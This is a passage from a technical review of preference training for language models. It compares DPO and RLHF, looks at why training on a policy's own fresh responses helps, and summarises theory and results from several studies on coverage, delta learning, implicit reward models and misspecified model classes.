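It picked the better source in eight of the nine comparisons in the table. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its new responses won 58 per cent of comparisons, but training on them improved it by 5.5 points, while training on stored responses improved it by 8.5.

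The researchers also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, to separate the effect of authorship from that of other properties of the text. In the first round, these pairs worked no better than Zephyr's own, giving a win rate of 13.5 per cent. After a round on UltraFeedback, training on the Llama 3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate from 20.8 to 29.3 per cent, much more than further training on UltraFeedback did. Neither result depends on Zephyr having written the responses. The paper attributes the first to the pairs' low diversity and the second to their high quality.

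The paper defines "diversity" narrowly, as the difference between the log-probabilities a model assigns to the two responses in a pair. UltraFeedback also pairs responses from models of different ability, which may give Zephyr a clearer contrast in quality than two responses from the same model would. The experiment didn't vary that contrast independently of which models wrote the responses, so it can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of a larger difference in quality.

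Tu and colleagues found that results in mathematics also depended on the starting model. One round of DPO on each model's own responses, labelled by a checker, raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average on four tests from 56.7 to 63.0 per cent, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's only from 25.4 to 25.7. This may be partly because a policy that rarely solves a problem has few correct answers to learn from, though the two models also differ in their earlier training.

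### Pairs written by weaker or stronger models

The difference between the responses may matter more than their quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it instead with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. The model had learned to add headings rather than to match the number in the preferred answers.

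They then applied the idea to Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning but before preference training. Two smaller models answered each prompt, and the answer from the larger of the two was always labeled as preferred, without a judge reading either one. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and Tülu's was 57.2 before this training.

| Preferred and rejected writers | Preferred writer's own score | Tülu after DPO |
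|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with much stronger writers and GPT-4o as judge | – | 63.0 |

The best pairs came from a model about as good as Tülu, but pairs from clearly weaker models also produced gains. Labelling pairs by model size was rough but useful, since GPT-4o agreed with those labels on 80.5 per cent of the best-performing set. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave a score of 62.9, no better than using size alone.

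Geng and colleagues explain how weak writers can help a stronger model with a simple classifier. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's parameters and the correct ones, so that 1 means perfect classification. Suppose the student has α = 0.8 and is right about 80 per cent of the time, while its two teachers have 0.3 and 0.1 and are right about 60 and 53 per cent of the time. Training the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one contributes a useful signal of

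(0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.072.

If the teachers' mistakes are unrelated to the student's, the signal is positive and a suitable amount of training improves the student. In a model with many parameters, most teachers satisfy this condition. If the teachers' mistakes reinforce the student's, training can make the student worse. The signal disappears if the teachers are equally good.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from the answers of Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5. Tülu generally improved more as the score gap widened between the model that generated the preferred answers and the one that generated the rejected answers, but gaps beyond about 0.55 points added no further improvement. Two datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from another strong model, with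 32 or 14 billion parameters. Both answers became less probable during training, so DPO may have been training Tülu to avoid good responses.

Tang and colleagues found a similar failure with strong responses. They had the final policy from their run on new responses write both responses in each pair, and the golden judge labelled them. A new policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, although the policy that wrote them won far more often. Pairing the final policy's responses with those of an earlier version, from update 800, increased the contrast but did not solve the problem. Training went better when the starting model wrote one response and the version from update 800 wrote the other. The original stored pairs, which resembled the starting model's output, were also hard to beat.

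Geng and colleagues did not train Tülu on its own responses with the same labeller, so their results don't show whether those would work better than other models' responses. They found that preference pairs can be useful even when they come from neither the policy nor a better model. The comparison with the original Tülu 3 data is approximate because it uses the published model, and a 0.4-point difference between separately trained models means little.

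### How far the results agree

Zephyr's results and Tang and colleagues' appear to conflict mostly because the starting models differed. Tang and colleagues had already trained their model to imitate the stored responses, so its new responses began at about the same quality as the dataset. Zephyr had no such training, and PairRM preferred the stored responses to Zephyr's own 60 per cent of the time, so using its own text meant giving up better examples. After a round of training on UltraFeedback improved Zephyr's responses, its own text worked better, as Llama 3's did from the start.

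The bold-heading experiment helps explain why Llama 3 still gained a little from stored responses that were usually worse than its own. A model can learn something useful from the difference between two responses even if neither is worth imitating. Llama 3 probably gained more from its own responses because those pairs compared things it was likely to write again.

Two differences might explain why a wide contrast was enough for Tülu but not for Tang and colleagues' policy. Their policy was about a tenth of Tülu's size, and larger policies in their experiments did better with responses from other stages of training. Their final policy's responses may also have been further from what the student could write than Qwen's answers were from Tülu's. Neither study varied the contrast and the distance separately for the same student, so both explanations remain untested.

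## Why fresh responses can help without new human labels

Most of the experiments that favoured a policy's own responses used no human judgments of those responses, usually relying on a reward model fitted to old comparisons. A simple argument suggests that fresh responses should gain nothing without new human judgments.

### The no-new-information argument

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. A frozen reward model is a processed form of the stored comparisons and whatever its base model already contained, and DPO has access to both. The reward model's labels for new responses therefore carry no new information about what people want.

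The argument's other premise is that RLHF and direct training return the same policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express the same reward functions and training reaches its optimum, regardless of how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the policy class contain the best of all possible policies.

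Suppose there are enough stored labels comparing A with B and B with C to show that B's reward is 1.10 higher than A's and C's is 1.61 higher than B's. A reward model fitted to these labels will label new pairs of A and C using a reward gap of 2.71 in favour of C. But a policy that fits the stored pairs exactly already has that implicit reward gap, so training on the new pairs does not change the policy.

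Experiments suggest that fresh responses can help without new human labels. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout and fitting the reward model to the same comparisons as DPO. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' summaries with human ones.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
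| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on stored pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, two passes | 52.2% | Not run |
| DPO on the starting model's responses, labelled by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on stored pairs, then on that policy's responses, labelled by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* calls the last two methods "online", but according to an appendix in a later version, each policy wrote all 25 responses per prompt before the updates began. With about 92,900 prompts and 128 pairs per update, the lag between writing a response and training on it grows to roughly 725 updates. These runs show that a reward model's labels can add something to the comparisons it learned from, but they do not test writing new responses at every update.

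One premise is false, because training did not reach its optimum. Swamy and colleagues measured the training objective itself, which combines the fit to the stored comparisons with a KL penalty, and found that the second stage of training improved it. This could not have happened if the policy had already been at the shared optimum. They reply that optimisation was equally imperfect in every run, but that could still hurt some methods more than others.

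### Coverage

PPO can measure the KL penalty directly on the responses the policy generates. DPO replaces the penalty with probability ratios on the stored responses, so it only loosely controls the probability of other responses.

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), a different group from the one that studied response lag, analyse this difference through coverage, meaning how well the data include the responses a policy might give. They assume that the reference policy wrote the data. Global coverage requires a constant C such that, for every policy π and every response,

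π(y | x) ≤ C · π_ref(y | x).

If π can be any policy, the reference must give every possible text a probability of at least 1/C. Partial coverage requires the inequality to hold only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference, so its constant is never larger and may be far smaller.

Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses like the stored ones. Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a multiple of C√ε, where C is the global coverage constant. For RLHF, the smaller partial coverage constant replaces C, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, even when its implicit reward is accurate on the data.

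Adding a third response to the report's first toy case shows how this can happen. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of 0. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, and β at 1, the best policy gives A 0.73 and B 0.27. Another policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. It has the same ratio of A to B, so its DPO loss is the same, and the implicit rewards of A and B are only 0.1 too low. But it gives 10 per cent probability to C, which appears in no stored pair, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. This example works with ordinary Bradley-Terry labels, while Xu and colleagues' earlier counterexample needed a labeller who always gave the same answer to the same comparison.

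If the reference instead gives C one chance in a million, the divergence is about 1.2 nats, which is finite but much larger than the best policy's 0.11. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, also point out that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output such a policy, since the proof shows only that one exists.

The guarantee for RLHF also weakens as β gets smaller. If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1, the optimal policy can raise the odds of C relative to another response by at most a factor of exp(2/β). With β at 1, that factor is 7.4, so the probability of C stays below 1 in 100,000. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is about 500 million, so the bound rules out very little.

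It can also be right for training to raise the probability of a response that is missing from the data. Suppose responses A, B and C have 1, 0 and 2 units of some quality, the starting model writes each a third of the time, and the policy can change only how much weight it gives to that quality. If the data contain only A and B, labellers prefer A by a reward gap of 1, and β is 1, DPO moves the probabilities to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. A and B both become less likely, and the unseen C becomes more likely. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can find the best response in this way when the features of the stored responses carry enough information about it.

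### HyPO

If DPO falls short because its loss doesn't use responses sampled from the current policy, sampling should help even when nobody labels the samples. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) uses unlabelled samples in this way. At each update, the program computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. It then samples new responses from the current policy and compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference to estimate the KL divergence. Training minimises the DPO loss plus λ times that divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

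In the case above, C has a probability of one in a million under the reference, and log[π(C) / π_ref(C)] is about 11.5, compared with 0.28 for A. Whenever the policy samples C, the penalty strongly pushes down C's probability.

| Reddit summaries | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% |
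| KL divergence from the reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO partly answers the argument that fresh responses add no new information. A new response adds no information about people's preferences, but it shows what the policy has started to do, which the stored comparisons don't. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still achieves higher win rates, and they suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward.

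### Judging and writing

Swamy and colleagues accept the information limit and look for an explanation in how hard the judge and the policy are to learn. In their maze example, a judge has to recognise routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction in every cell. Suppose a maze has 100 cells, and a learner knows the walls but not the goal. There are 100 possible goals, so fewer than 7 bits of information are enough to identify the right one. A policy that picks one of four directions in each cell has 4¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or 200 bits, and very few of them are best for any goal. A learner who first identifies the goal and then works out the route never has to consider the rest.

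The formal claim concerns a set of simple reward models and the policies that are optimal for at least one of them. If the policy class contains all of these policies, fitting a simple reward model and then optimising it gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons while allowing only these policies. This adds an assumption that people's preferences are simple, so the data processing inequality still holds.

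The theorem does not show that training finds a simple reward model, and in practice the reward model and the policy usually have the same architecture and size. Swamy and colleagues rely on the observation that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions. They argue that a policy is more complicated than a reward model because each token's probability must account for every way the response might continue. In one experiment, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of 25 summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's size did, which is evidence that judging summaries is comparatively simple.

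They also tested several rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New responses keep the policy closer to the reference | Use the same DPO penalty in every run | The gap remained |
| More examples make the search easier | Label responses to nearly three times as many prompts | Win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6%, and from 60.8% to 61.2% in the larger model |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Replace the stored pairs with the starting model's responses, labelled by GPT-4o | A second stage still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2% |
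| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | Compare them with DPO's implicit reward as judges | They do, but they also judge familiar responses better |

The first test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same penalty has more effect on text the policy is likely to write, as the coverage argument holds. The third test also suggests that the source of the responses mattered. With the original stored pairs, training on the starting model's responses with reward-model labels beat ordinary DPO by 6.4 points. When the starting model had also written the stored pairs, the lead was 2.0 points. But GPT-4o both labelled this second set of pairs and judged the results, which may have helped ordinary DPO.

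If fresh responses help because judging is easier than writing, they should stop helping on tasks where judging is just as hard. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests two such tasks. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and a second stage raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 per cent. In the other, the score counted the words a summary shared, in the same order, with a hidden human summary. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary, and could then write it out. The second stage gave 0.352, compared with 0.354 for DPO alone.

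Both predictions came true, but both results have other possible causes. At the low sampling temperature used, 25 two-word summaries of the same post probably included many repeats, leaving little contrast between the best and the worst. A reward model without access to the hidden summary is also likely to produce poor labels, which wouldn't be expected to help under any theory.

Tang and colleagues' replay experiment also casts doubt on the idea that the main benefit comes from the reward model's simplicity. If it did, their shuffled data, which had a reward model's labels, should have kept more of that benefit. But on most datasets, the shuffled data did little better than the ordinary stored pairs.

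Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge one version of the judging-and-writing explanation, in which DPO's implicit reward judges badly because it must also learn to write good responses. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the policy's chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ is 1 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that succeeded once in a trillion attempts would still succeed only about twice in 100 million.

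They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. Pythia 1B's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for an explicit reward model. Yet the policy generated no valid routes, so it had learned to recognise them without learning to produce them.

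Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's reliance on particular words. Training it to favour one answer may not raise a paraphrase's score, and may even lower it, because the paraphrase uses different tokens. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response, which can be similar for an answer and its paraphrase. Explicit models did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but had no general advantage when the subject changed to mathematics or code. On this account, labelling new responses with an explicit reward model lets DPO learn from generalisations that its implicit reward would not have made.

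This doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' claim about policies. The Hamiltonian experiment shows that DPO can produce a model that is excellent at judging responses but useless at writing them, so another method is needed to turn that judgment into better writing. Reinforcement learning couldn't do this in the experiment either, because a policy that never writes a valid route never receives a reward for one.

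### Coverage that improves from round to round

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the data, while Kim and colleagues study how it changes as the policy learns. A first batch of labels needs to move the policy only part of the way to its target. The new policy then generates more of the responses that matter, so the next batch is more informative. In the earlier case, where the reference policy generates A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, 6 per cent of its pairs compare B with C. For a policy trained on rewards half their true size, the figure would be 18 per cent, and for the optimal policy it is 30 per cent.

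Their theorem describes each response by a list of features and lets training adjust the weight θ on each one. Here coverage C compares how much the features vary in the target policy's responses and in the sampler's, taking the worst case within a distance R of the target. A larger C means worse coverage. For any method that learns only from pairs written by the starting model, there are cases in which getting θ within ε of the correct value takes at least about

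C / ε²

labelled pairs. On-policy DPO needs about

max( R² / ε², C · ln(R/ε) ),

spread over roughly ln(R/ε) rounds. Ignoring constants, let C be 1,000, R be 7 and ε be 0.1. The first formula gives 100,000 pairs and the second gives 4,900. Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential, which describes the factor multiplying C. The total still grows with 1/ε² in both formulas, so for high precision the saving levels off at about C/R², or 20 times in this example.

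The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some θ gives the target policy exactly. The target's responses must vary in every feature, coverage must change smoothly with distance, and rewards must not be too large relative to β. Each batch must exceed a minimum size that grows with C. The labeller must follow people's true preferences in every round.

Under that last assumption, every round brings new information about people, so the theorem doesn't explain why fresh responses can help without new human labels. Kim and colleagues note that with a frozen reward model, the policy converges to the reward model's preferences instead. They also prove that when a policy is trained on differences between a reward model's scores, its error again falls quickly with new responses, but not below the reward model's error. Fresh responses can therefore reduce the number of cheap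 reward-model labels needed, but they don't make those labels reflect people's preferences more faithfully.

The experiments use frozen reward models. A 1.4-billion-parameter summariser kept improving over five rounds of new responses, while a copy that made five passes over the first round's data stopped improving after the first pass. Llama 3 8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds of new responses, compared with 41.3 per cent after three passes over a fixed set. The runs with new responses also included more distinct responses, so variety could explain some of the difference.

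Kim and colleagues also show that only some of the data has to be fresh. If half of each batch comes from a fixed set of comparisons chosen to be informative about every feature, two rounds are enough and C drops out of the formula. Choosing that set requires a calculation over all possible prompts and responses, which isn't practical for ordinary text.

### When a model cannot represent the truth

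Kim and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the target. Gopalan and colleagues drop this assumption and show that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often the data compare each pair of responses. In a version of their main example with β set to 10, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting policy writes each a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering B's.

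Suppose labels are unlimited, but nearly all compare A with C. DPO matches their true reward gap of 1 by setting θ close to 0.1. The probability of A rises to 0.37, and that of B, the best response, falls to 0.30. Expected reward drops from 2 to 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ near −0.05 and raise B's probability instead.

New responses can fix this without new human labels. The starting policy writes all three responses equally often, so pairs sampled from it compare them equally often. If a reward model has learned the correct gaps from the few stored comparisons that include B, it can label the new pairs, and DPO then sets θ to about −0.04. The stored labels already contained the necessary information. Sampling changed how much each comparison counted, and a developer who knew the right weights could have applied them to the stored data instead.

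*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses which preference learning methods perform better when the reward model, the policy class or both are too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
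| Policy class does not | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win |

When only the policy class is limited, they prove that online DPO sometimes can't close the gap, so the repair above won't always work. When the policy and reward classes are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF ties with stored DPO, and online DPO can beat both. The online DPO in these proofs gets its labels from people's true preferences, so its advantage is not evidence for labeling with a frozen reward model.

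Small experiments with GPT-2 Large are consistent with the table. RLHF did better than DPO when Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained only the last part of the reward model.

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even if both models could represent the truth. Shi and colleagues describe a two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model's error can then shrink like k · log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs about a third as many comparisons, ignoring constants. DPO lacks this advantage because the right probability for the first token also depends on the reference policy's probabilities for the second, which involve the other features. This is a precise example of Swamy and colleagues' idea. However, the reward model must be fitted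 with a method that looks for sparse solutions, which ordinary reward-model training does not use.

### If people label the new responses

These explanations are mostly compatible because they concern different parts of training. Swamy et al. and Razin et al. disagree with some earlier accounts of why reward models judge well, but both groups expect a reward model to extract something from the stored labels that DPO misses. The explanations differ more in their predictions for cases where people, rather than a frozen model, judge the policy's new responses.

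| Explanation | What new responses add with a frozen labeller | Prediction with new human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Song and colleagues | A measurement of how far the policy has moved | DPO should close much of its gap with RLHF, because labels now reach responses the old data missed |
| Simpler judging, Swamy and colleagues | A way to turn a simple reward model into a policy | A reward model should still need fewer human labels than DPO |
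| Reliance on particular words, Razin and colleagues | Labels that carry over to new wording | The reward model's lead should shrink, because people now judge the wording the policy uses |
| Improving coverage, Kim and colleagues | Faster progress towards the reward model's preferences | Equally fast progress, but towards people's preferences |
| Limited models, Gopalan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues | A better balance of comparisons | A poor reward model should improve near the current policy, but a limited policy class stays limited |

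A direct test would have people compare the current policy's responses throughout training and give the same labels to two runs, one using DPO and the other refitting a reward model. If coverage alone explains the benefit, the two runs should finish close together. If the benefit comes from judging being simpler, the reward model run should do better, especially when labels are scarce and responses are long. The studies described earlier that refreshed their labels, from Ziegler and colleagues to Ye and Benton, mostly trained the policy through a reward model or a grader, so they show that new judgments help but not which explanation is right.
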